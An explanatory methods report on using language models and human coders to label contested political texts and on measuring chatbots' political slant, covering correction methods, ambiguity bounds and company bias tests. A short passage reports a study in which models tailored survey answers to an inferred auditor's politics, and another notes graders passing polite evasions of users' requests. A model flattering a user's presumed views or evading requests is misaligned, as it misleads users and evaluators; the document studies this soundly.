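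Variation in a model's labels between runs sometimes helps identify texts that human coders disagree on. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven models ten times each at a higher temperature. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41 per cent of the texts that the coders had disagreed on and 11 per cent of the others. For the larger Gemma 3 model, the figures were 2 and 1 per cent, so variation between its runs was almost no help in identifying these texts. Variation caused by small changes to the prompt was a more dependable signal. Across 64 versions of the prompt, six of the seven models varied more in their labels when the coders had disagreed on the text.

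A model's label probabilities can provide a similar signal from a single run. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that human coders agreed more about media bias in a sentence when a model assigned most of its probability to one label. The pattern was clear for two models and weaker for a third.

### Predicting how people will split

A researcher can ask a model to estimate what share of coders would say yes, rather than treating variation in the model's own answers as a substitute for human disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared asking for this estimate with asking for the most likely human label ten times and counting the answers, using datasets on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers.

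On texts that strongly divided coders, the stated share was closer to the human share in 98 per cent of comparisons. But it was better at predicting the majority label in only 28 per cent. A team that needs both a distribution and a single label may therefore need two different prompts.

Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason through problems with one verifiable answer. On the most divisive texts, the reasoning versions did better in only 18 per cent of comparisons. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step usually helped, so the problem may be training that rewards a single correct answer, rather than reasoning itself. The study tested models from the DeepSeek-R1 generation and earlier, and later ones may do better.

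Including examples of human labels in the prompt improved the predicted shares in 80 per cent of comparisons on hate speech, but in none on chatbot preferences. A team therefore has to test this method on its own kind of text. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) finds that models can identify the emotion people see in a text without reproducing how uncertain people are about it.

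To distinguish sentence A from sentence B, the model would have to predict each camp's answers separately.

### Asking a model to answer as a partisan

Researchers commonly attempt this with persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a certain kind of person. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) applied it to abusive conversations and hate speech about Brexit. The study collected labels from several personas for each text, trained classifiers to predict each persona's labels, and compared these classifiers with ones trained on human labels. This tests whether a classifier can learn the personas' labels. Labels that follow a simple stereotype could pass this test because they are easy to predict.

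Vallejo Vera and Driggers told their models to answer as an average citizen or as a citizen with little information. Neither instruction reduced the effect of party names, and both seemed to increase it slightly. In *Beyond Demographics*, demographic information did not help the model with unfamiliar coders either.

Mentioning politics in a prompt changes a model's answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that describing the person asking in partisan terms moved models' survey answers much more than describing them neutrally, for example as a student doing homework. But a change in the expected direction can still be too large or too small, or appear on texts where the real political camps agree.

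None of these experiments compared partisan personas with real partisans labelling the same political texts. In such a test, the personas would have to reproduce the gap between left- and right-leaning coders on sentence A and show no gap on B. If the left-leaning persona said yes to B and the right-leaning persona said no, their labels would show a partisan dispute that the real coders did not have. A right-leaning persona that always rejected A would miss the one in five right-leaning coders who accepted it. Until a persona passes this kind of test on similar texts, its labels are only predictions of a group's answers and cannot replace them.

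### Dividing the work between models and people

| Task | What a model can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Define a contested concept | Suggest borderline examples | Choose the definition and justify it |
| Improve a codebook | Find texts on which several models disagree | Decide what the rule should be |
| Apply a tested codebook | Label most or all of the collection | Label a random sample and compare the model's errors by party |
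| Find texts that may divide the public | Estimate the share who would say yes | Check the estimates against real answers |
| Measure how a public or political camp judges a text | Help to select texts for a survey | Provide the answers |

A team that uses a language model to apply a codebook should hide party names from the model if the codebook bases labels only on a text's wording. The team can also repeat the party-name experiment on its own texts by showing the model each sentence once with each party's name, using a new session each time. This is easier with a model than with human coders, who would remember the sentence.

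People should also check texts on which the models agree. Suppose the models agree on 9,000 of 10,000 sentences, and trained coders from both camps review a random 200 of the 9,000. If they find no errors, the error rate among the 9,000 is probably below about 1.5 per cent, because a higher rate would produce at least one error in such a sample more than 95 per cent of the time. About 135 labels could still be wrong, which would matter if most of those sentences came from one small party.

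Reviewers should record their own labels before they see the model's. In an experiment with 350 crowd workers, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that a model's suggestions did not make people label subjective texts faster, but did make them more confident in their answers.

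## Drawing political conclusions from disputed labels

Researchers usually label speeches to estimate something else, such as how much more often opposition politicians use populist language than government politicians do. Wrong labels distort that estimate, but researchers can correct it if they know the right labels for a random sample of the speeches. This correction does not work for speeches that a codebook allows coders to label either way, because those speeches have no single right label.

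### How wrong labels change a comparison

Suppose a codebook settles every case, and 20 per cent of government speeches and 30 per cent of opposition speeches are populist. A classifier finds 80 per cent of the populist speeches on each side and wrongly labels 10 per cent of the others populist. It will report 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 24 per cent for the government and 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 31 per cent for the opposition, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to seven. If the error rates are the same on both sides,

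measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

which here is (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) × 10 = 7. Random errors usually weaken a relationship in this way. In a regression with several variables, though, errors in one variable can push the estimates for the others in either direction.

Classification errors that differ by party can make populism appear related to party when it is not. Suppose that 25 per cent of speeches on both sides are populist and that the classifier again finds 80 per cent of them. But it has learned to associate the opposition with populism, so it wrongly labels 15 per cent of the opposition's other speeches populist, compared with 5 per cent of the government's. To the nearest point, it will again report 24 per cent for the government and 31 per cent for the opposition. With equal numbers of speeches from each side, its overall accuracy is 87.5 per cent in both examples.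 Only checking its errors by party would distinguish them. Using the classifier to label more speeches would make the false gap look more certain, because it would narrow the confidence interval.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression with labels that were 90 per cent accurate. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. On a real dataset about misinformation, a language model was 78 per cent accurate, and its estimate of the proportion of misinformation was off by nine percentage points.

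Taking a majority vote among several coders or models does not solve the problem. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, analyse regressions that use a label to explain something else, such as whether censors delete a post. The bias in the regression's equation is the average of

(assigned label − true label) × (change in the equation if the label switches from no to yes)

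A vote among coders may make labeling errors rarer, but the remaining errors can still bias an estimate substantially if they are related to the outcome. A literature review in *Automated Content Misclassification Causes Bias in Regression. Can We Fix It?* found that communication researchers rarely acknowledge bias from misclassification.

### Party manifestos with one coder each

Human coding can cause the same bias. The Comparative Manifesto Project has coders assign each statement in a party's election manifesto to a policy category. Its left–right scale subtracts the percentage of statements in left-wing categories from the percentage in right-wing ones. Political scientists use the scores widely, but nearly every manifesto was labelled only once, by a single coder, so the published data contain no disagreement to measure.

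In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) asked trained coders to label sample manifestos, then compared their answers with each other and with the project's own "gold standard" codings. For each category they estimated a misclassification matrix, a table of how often coders put statements that belong in one category into another.

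Where coders put misclassified statements matters as much as how many they misclassify. Suppose 30 per cent of a manifesto's statements are left-wing, 20 per cent are right-wing and the rest are neither, so its score is 20 − 30 = −10. If coders put a tenth of the left-wing statements in right-wing categories, the score becomes 23 − 27 = −4. If they put those statements in neutral categories, it becomes 20 − 27 = −7. If they only confuse one left-wing category with another, it stays at −10.

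Mikhaylov and colleagues concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and that the project should greatly simplify its categories. Simpler categories would probably increase agreement, but researchers could no longer study differences between the categories that had been merged. The comparison also treats the project's own codings as correct, although some of the test coders' differing answers may have been defensible.

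Errors can also arise before anyone codes the text, because a party could have expressed the same policies in a slightly different manifesto. Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009), in *Treating Words as Data with Error*, estimated this kind of error and used the estimates to correct biased results in prominent published research.

### Correcting machine labels with expert ones

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), combines machine labels for all texts with expert labels for a random sample. It replaces each text's label with

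Ỹ_i = g_i + (R_i/π_i)(Y_i − g_i)

Here Y_i is the expert's label for a text, and g_i is a statistical model's prediction of that label from the machine label and other information about the text. R_i is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 if not, and π_i is the probability that the researchers would choose the text for expert labelling. The researchers split the texts into groups and predict each group's labels with a model trained on the other groups, so that the model can't just repeat labels it was trained on.

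If no expert labelled a text, Ỹ_i equals the prediction. Suppose experts label 500 of 10,000 speeches, so π_i is 0.05. For a speech with a prediction of 0.3 that an expert calls populist, Ỹ_i is 0.3 + 20 × 0.7 = 14.3. This number means nothing for the speech itself, but it lets one reviewed speech stand in for about 20 speeches in the collection. Over repeated random draws, R_i/π_i averages 1, so Ỹ_i averages

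g_i + (Y_i − g_i) = Y_i

The prediction cancels out, so the method removes bias however poor the machine labels are. Better machine labels only make the result more precise.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same principle. For a simple percentage, its basic form is

corrected share = machine's share in all texts + average of (expert label − machine label) in the sample

In the invented case with no true gap, the experts' share would average about one point above the classifier's for government speeches and six points below it for opposition speeches. Both corrected shares would be 25 per cent (24 + 1 for government and 31 − 6 for opposition).

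The gain in precision can be small. With 400 expert labels per side and a very large collection, the corrected gap has a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.1 for the expert labels alone. When Egami and colleagues tested DSL on the topics of bills in the US Congress, its typical error was 14 per cent lower than that of expert labels alone, and 31 per cent lower when the language model had seen five examples. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) notes that researchers have no formula for deciding in advance whether to use DSL, use PPI or buy more expert labels.

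Researchers must choose the expert sample at random, with known probabilities. They may give speeches on which several language models disagree a higher chance of selection, provided that every speech has some chance. They should not replace the machine's labels only on the reviewed texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that this can leave bias in the estimate, since the machine's errors remain in all the other texts. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, advises against using a model for measurement when researchers cannot collect labels to check its errors.

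### Corrected towards whose labels?

DSL's proof shows only that the average of Ỹ_i equals the average of the experts' labels. It holds whatever those labels measure, even if they record only the length of each speech. If one team's experts define populism as a set of ideas and another's define it as a style of speech, both teams can correct the same classifier's output and get unbiased estimates of different quantities. More expert labels would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't bring the two estimates closer together.

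In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) extend the method to projects in which ordinary coders label a random sample and an expert adjudicates only some of those texts. The adjudicated labels correct the coders' labels, which then correct the machine's. In simulations where the coders' labels contained useful information, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 per cent compared with using only the adjudicated labels. For subjective tasks, they define the true label as the one their adjudication procedure would assign, so researchers must also assume that the procedure captures the concept.

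Egami and Shin propose a correction that needs no expert labels. It uses at least three imperfect sets of labels, for example from different language models, and assumes that their errors are independent given the true label and the observed features of the text. This assumption is weaker than Dawid and Skene's assumption of independent errors, because it allows for models all making more errors on the same complicated sentences. But the correction still requires each text to have one true label.

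### Bounds for speeches without one right label

A researcher can calculate how much the result could change if people settled the disputed texts differently. Suppose reviewers sort two sets of speeches as follows.

| | Clearly populist | Disputed | Clearly not populist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| Opposition | 30% | 20% | 50% |

If no disputed speech counts as populist, the opposition leads by 10 points (30 − 20). If all of them count, it leads by 15 (50 − 35). But if each disputed speech may go either way, the result can range from a 5-point government lead, when only the government's disputed speeches count (30 − 35 = −5), to a 30-point opposition lead, when only the opposition's do (50 − 20 = 30).

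*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which compared 13 language models with human coders, turns this reasoning into a method called ambiguity-aware bounds. Let A_i be 1 if text i is ambiguous and 0 if it is not, and let Ŷ_i be its label from a person or a model. The share of yes labels among N texts then lies between

(1/N) Σ (1 − A_i)Ŷ_i and (1/N) Σ [(1 − A_i)Ŷ_i + A_i]

The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as no and the upper bound counts every one as yes, so for a single share, the distance between them is the share of ambiguous texts.

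This formula assumes that the labels of unambiguous texts are correct and that the researchers have identified all the ambiguous ones. Calling a clear text ambiguous only makes the bounds wider than necessary, but missing an ambiguous text can make them too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend treating a text as ambiguous whenever reviewers cannot rule out another defensible label.

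Reviewers don't have to read every text. They judge a random sample, while disagreement among language models provides a rough indicator, Â_i, for the whole collection. If S_i is 1 for reviewed texts, the corrected indicator is

Ã_i = Â_i + (S_i/Pr(S_i = 1))(A_i − Â_i)

This applies DSL's correction to ambiguity. Suppose 10 per cent of all speeches are marked as ambiguous because the models disagree on them. In the random sample, 12 per cent are marked this way, but the reviewers find 16 per cent ambiguous, so the corrected share is 10 + (16 − 12) = 14 per cent. In an extended version, the reviewers also correct wrong labels on clear texts in the sample, so the machine labels no longer have to be perfect.

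The same method works for regressions. A coefficient in an ordinary linear regression is a weighted sum of the labels, Σ w_i Y_i, so changing a text's label from no to yes changes the coefficient by w_i. The researcher finds the lower bound by counting ambiguous texts with negative weights as yes and those with positive weights as no, and the upper bound by doing the opposite. In the invented comparison, government speeches have negative weights and opposition speeches have positive ones, so the bounds are again −5 and 30.

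### Climate change as a security issue

Nakamura and colleagues applied the bounds to Arias's (2022) study of which states present climate change as a security threat at the United Nations. Arias argued that the five permanent members of the Security Council gain from moving the issue to the Council, while small island states may resist because they would lose control over the agenda.

Three researchers independently labelled a random sample of 200 speech segments and recorded whether another label would be defensible. One of them then re-examined every segment that any of them had found ambiguous or that they had labelled differently, and classified 24 as ambiguous. In one borderline speech, the speaker listed climate change alongside refugees, war and violence, but it was unclear whether the speaker was connecting them.

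Seven language models labelled all 4,525 segments. The researchers used the models' majority label in a regression that controlled for each country's wealth, population, military spending and other characteristics. They compared the bounds with two ordinary estimates. One used the models' labels as they were, and the other used DSL and treated the human coders' majority label as the truth. Both estimates were much more precise than the bounds, but different defensible labels for the ambiguous segments could change the sign of the estimated coefficient.

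This shows that the definition leaves enough room for coding choices to decide the direction of the result. It does not refute Arias's argument, because the result reverses only if people settle the ambiguous segments in a particular pattern. The bounds are also uncertain, because one person made the final decision about ambiguity and each reviewed segment represented about 23 in the collection. The sample size alone leaves a plausible range of about 8 to 17 per cent for the share of ambiguous segments.

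Researchers sometimes handle disagreement by picking one coder's label at random for each text, recalculating the result and repeating this many times. If the invented comparison had 1,000 speeches per side and coders split evenly on every disputed speech, about 95 per cent of the recalculated gaps would fall between 10.7 and 14.3 points. The range is narrow because the random choices mostly cancel out. Nakamura and colleagues consider this approach suitable when a right label exists but the researchers are unsure what it is. When several labels are defensible, the average depends on how much weight each reading gets, and a real definition might settle most of one party's disputed speeches in the same direction.

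### Reporting rival definitions and coder groups

The rival definitions of populism show how this could happen. Suppose the clearly populist speeches meet both definitions, while each disputed speech meets only one. Of all the government's speeches, 4 per cent are populist only in their ideas and 11 per cent only in their style, which together make up its disputed 15 per cent. Of all the opposition's speeches, 14 per cent are populist only in their ideas and 6 per cent only in their style, which make up its disputed 20 per cent. The team also asks left-leaning and right-leaning coders to judge the speeches without a definition. The results are invented, and the intervals assume random samples of 400 government speeches and 400 opposition speeches.

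| What counts as populist | Government | Opposition | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist ideas | 24% | 44% | 20 (14 to 26) |
| Populist style | 31% | 36% | 5 (−2 to 12) |
| Both ideas and style | 20% | 30% | 10 (4 to 16) |
| Either ideas or style | 35% | 50% | 15 (8 to 22) |
| Left-leaning coders' judgement | 32% | 36% | 4 (−3 to 11) |
| Right-leaning coders' judgement | 22% | 44% | 22 (16 to 28) |
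| Each disputed speech either way | 20–35% | 30–50% | −5 to 30 (−11 to 36) |

The team can conclude that the opposition expressed populist ideas more often, but not that it used a populist style more often, because the interval for style includes zero. The interval for the left-leaning coders' judgement also includes zero, and allowing for differences between individual coders would widen the intervals for both camps. The headline "The opposition is more populist" is therefore too broad, although the opposition is ahead in every row with a single estimate.

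With other speeches, the definition could determine which side appears more populist. If 14 percentage points of the government's disputed speeches and only 2 of the opposition's were populist in style alone, the government would lead by 34 to 32 per cent under a definition based on style. The team should therefore choose the definitions before seeing the results and report the results for all of them, so that nobody can pick the one that favours a particular party.

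Getting every group of coders to label every speech is expensive, but researchers can instead correct machine labels separately for each group. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested this by estimating the average rating that each of three age groups gave to the offensiveness of Reddit comments. When GPT-5.2 answered as a person of the relevant background, confidence intervals based on its ratings contained the group's average only 13 per cent of the time. Correcting its ratings with human ones raised this to 95 per cent.

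Mehrotra and colleagues also tried collecting more human ratings from groups that the model predicted badly. Compared with choosing ratings at random, this reduced the average error for people aged 50 and over from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but raised the average error across all three age groups from 3.9 to 6.0 points. Extra ratings for one group leave fewer for the others, so a team that wants to compare political camps may do better by setting a minimum number of ratings for each camp.

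### Are wide bounds any use?

A critic can object that readers learn almost nothing from a range of −5 to 30, and that its ends are unrealistic. A definition would produce −5 only if it counted every disputed government speech as populist and no disputed opposition speech. Nakamura and colleagues accept that the bounds may be uninformative when ambiguity is widespread, and they present them as a supplement to a good codebook.

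Still, a team can work out how unevenly people would have to settle the disputes to reverse the result. Let a_o and a_g be the shares of disputed opposition and government speeches that count as populist. The gap in points is then

10 + 20a_o − 15a_g

The government can lead only if a_g exceeds a_o by more than two thirds. If the team has good reason to think the two shares differ by at most half, the gap is between 2.5 and 22.5 points, and the opposition stays ahead. The team has to support that limit with evidence, for example by showing that both parties' disputed speeches raise similar questions.

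Other methods get narrower bounds from different assumptions. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses outside evidence of models' accuracy to bound a share or a regression coefficient. These bounds suit researchers who believe a true label exists but cannot observe it. They do not help when people dispute which label is true, because a model's accuracy then depends on whose labels the researchers compare it with.

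A wide range can also show the team where more work would help. Suppose the team adds a rule about attacks on judges, and reviewers can then settle three fifths of the disputed speeches on each side, labelling a third of those populist. Now 23 per cent of the government's speeches are clearly populist and 6 per cent are disputed, compared with 34 and 8 per cent of the opposition's. The opposition's populist share is therefore higher by between 34 − 29 = 5 and 42 − 23 = 19 percentage points, however people settle the remaining disputes.

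## Judging whether a chatbot's answers are politically slanted

People can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer on the minimum wage is slanted, just as they disagree about whether a speech is populist. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, partly because it is subjective. Anyone who tests a chatbot for slant still has to decide whose judgement counts. Some researchers ask members of the public for their own opinion, as in descriptive coding. Companies that build chatbots write a definition and have a language model apply it, as in prescriptive coding. Other researchers call an answer neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it equally, which is similar to how Community Notes works.

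### Asking Democrats and Republicans

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Participants compared answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them. They made 180,126 assessments, or about 18 each, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

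Participants, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning significantly to the left. They rated one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall works, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that participants found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

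The agreement between the parties is informative because partisans often think news coverage is biased against their own side. If that tendency had driven the results, Democrats would have said the models leaned right. But people who agree that an answer leans left may still disagree about whether that is a fault.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The models then gave more ambivalent answers, which participants perceived as more neutral. The change was clearest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. The result does not show whether the answers became fairer or only more noncommittal, since either could make people see less slant.

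Participants' ratings may also reflect the reputation of chatbots in general. Hiding the models' names prevents participants from judging an answer by the company behind it, but people of both parties may have heard that chatbots are left-wing and expect their answers to be. That expectation could make every model look more left-wing than it is. It is less likely to explain why participants rated Gemini as more neutral than OpenAI's models, because it would affect the ratings of both. Researchers could measure its influence by showing people the same answer and telling a random half that a person wrote it.

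### Letting a model apply a definition

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use language models to grade chatbots' answers for political bias. The table compares OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) with Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, with five questions on each of 100 topics, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, each pair making requests from opposing political perspectives |
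| What counts as bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side when several are legitimate, or refusing without good reason | Helping one side with more depth, engagement or evidence; the test scores counterarguments and refusals separately |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Check on the grader | Reference answers created by OpenAI | Grades from Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |

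OpenAI's scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Its older models scored up to 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Even OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero. Bias was greatest on emotionally charged prompts, especially liberal ones. This asymmetry may come from the models, but the liberal prompts may also have been more provocative than the conservative ones. People's politics may also affect how they judge whether two prompts are equally charged.

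OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so the share among political responses must be higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75 per cent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses did, 0.01 per cent of all responses would equal about one in 575 political responses, which is still low.

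Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent on Anthropic's main measure, even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 at 96, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94, GPT-5 at 89 and Llama 4 at 66. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the AI-run site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic's October midterms post gave Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 a score of 99 per cent. The site could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or a confidence interval for that result in the Anthropic pages it checked.

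### What agreement between graders proves

In the 2025 test, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a model had been even-handed in 92 per cent of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. These figures are high partly because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed a random 90 per cent of pairs, roughly the six models' average score, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent. Correcting for chance reduces 92 per cent agreement to (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.56, and 85 per cent to 0.17.

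According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The definition left room for dispute over whether a polite evasion is even-handed. The two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the graders apply the definition consistently. Under Anthropic's definition, the evidence in both answers should be similarly strong. Someone who thinks the research clearly favours one side would expect an honest model to fail this criterion. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only when there are several legitimate viewpoints, so whoever writes or applies the rule has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. OpenAI checked its grader against reference answers that illustrate its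 own standard of objectivity, so the check does not test whether people outside the company would accept that standard.

Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that technology executives are left to decide the models' ideological direction until better tools exist. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of bias could give quite different results. It has published its prompts and grading instructions, so critics can change the definition of bias and rerun the test.

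### Making equal approval the definition

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed judging an answer by whether people on each side of a debate say it fairly includes their perspective. The percentage who say so should be as high as possible and the same on both sides. He called this "maximum equal approval" and compared it to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

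Under Stray's definition, an answer may change people's minds as long as both sides consider it fair. He rejected training chatbots never to change anyone's political opinions. Such a chatbot would have to hide or dispute good arguments that might persuade someone.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned the idea into a formula. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of answer y. The first step is to discard any answer if another one would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

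y* = argmin over y in P of |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The researchers tested this on 20 issues that divide Americans over values, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts and collected five models' ordinary answers to each. They also had GPT write an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on trade-offs. The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it.

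The table shows average approval across the 20 issues. A score of 0 means everyone strongly disagreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and 1 means everyone strongly agreed.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it was on the frontier | Issues on which it was the neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
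| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

Grok's ordinary answers were almost equally popular with both sides, but they were never the neutral choice because other answers nearly always pleased at least one side more without pleasing the other less. The other four models' ordinary answers were more popular with liberals. GPT had the widest gap, which fits how people perceived OpenAI's models in the earlier survey. The ranking differs from the one in Anthropic's test, where Llama did far worse than GPT, but the two tests also used different versions of GPT and different set-ups.

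On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. A score of 0.60 is closer to the middle of the scale (0.5) than to "agree" (0.75). It does not mean that 60 per cent of each side approved.

Each answer also had only about 19 raters, or about nine per side if the sides were equal. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the two sides' average ratings of a single answer has a standard error of about 0.14, which is more than GPT's average gap of 0.12. The study is therefore much better evidence about kinds of answer than about any one answer. For one kind of answer on one issue, the standard error is about 0.04, so the results of some close comparisons may be due to chance.

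Stray and colleagues define the sides by people's positions on each issue rather than by party. Many participants held liberal positions on some issues and conservative ones on others, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main left–right divide. A party's average can hide these differences within the party. If a third of Republicans want a higher minimum wage, their approval of an answer that supports it will raise the party's average and make the answer look less divisive than it is.

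### An 80–50 answer against a 60–60 answer

Suppose a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise. Answer 1 argues for a rise at length and mentions the objections in one sentence. 80 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans approve of it. Answer 2 gives each side a paragraph, and 60 per cent of each party approve of it. To compare perceived slant, assume that the parties are the same size and that everyone who disapproves of an answer thinks it favours the other party.

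| Method | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 65% | 60% | 1 |
| Perceived slant | 25% say it favours Democrats and 10% say Republicans | 20% say each | 2 |
| OpenAI's definition | one-sided coverage | both sides covered | 2 |
| Anthropic's definition | depends on the answer to the opposite request | depends on the answer to the opposite request | neither |
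| Maximum equal approval | gap of 30 points | no gap | 2 |

Anthropic's method compares a model's answers to two opposing requests, so it cannot score either answer alone. Suppose a Democrat asked for the case for a rise and got answer 1, while a Republican asked for the case against and got an equally thorough answer that 50 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans approved of. The pair would count as even-handed, although approval of each answer differs by 30 points between the parties. Each party's average approval across the two answers would be 65 per cent, higher than for answer 2. A one-sided answer can therefore be acceptable when users ask for an argument, even if it would be slanted as a reply to an open question.

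Under maximum equal approval, answer 2 wins only until someone writes an answer that is more popular with both parties. If 70 per cent of Democrats and 65 per cent of Republicans approve of a new answer, answer 2 drops off the frontier and the new answer wins, despite the five-point gap between the parties.

The rule can also give up a lot of approval for a small gain in equality. If the only alternative to answer 1 had 51 per cent approval in each party, it would win, even though Republican approval would rise by one point and Democratic approval would fall by 29. A wider choice would often include a better compromise, but a survey can test only a few answers.

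### Vague answers and unpopular facts

An answer that offends nobody may also be uninformative. A refusal can appear free of slant, but maximum equal approval gives it no advantage if both sides prefer a fuller answer. The rule therefore offers some protection against empty answers, though not against vague ones that people like. In the experiment, participants strongly disliked 4 per cent of the balanced answers and 7 per cent of the ordinary ones. When they disliked a balanced answer, they complained more often about its clarity or about false balance, as when one participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

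Switching to balanced answers would reduce approval most among opponents of abortion rights. Their approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for the one written from their own perspective. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people objecting to hearing the other side at all. Removing the other side's argument would please those people but make the answer less balanced.

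Accuracy is a harder problem, because judging answers by both sides' approval can favour the less informative one. Suppose 90 per cent of one side and 40 per cent of the other approve of an answer that cites a well-established finding. If 60 per cent of each side approve of the answer without the finding, that version scores higher. Stray and colleagues avoided most such cases by choosing disputes about values, for example whether to tax carbon rather than whether the climate is changing. They suggest that having to satisfy opposing sides may encourage factual answers, but they did not test this. Until someone does, researchers can have experts check the answers first, reject those that contain errors or omit essential facts, and survey the two sides only about the rest.
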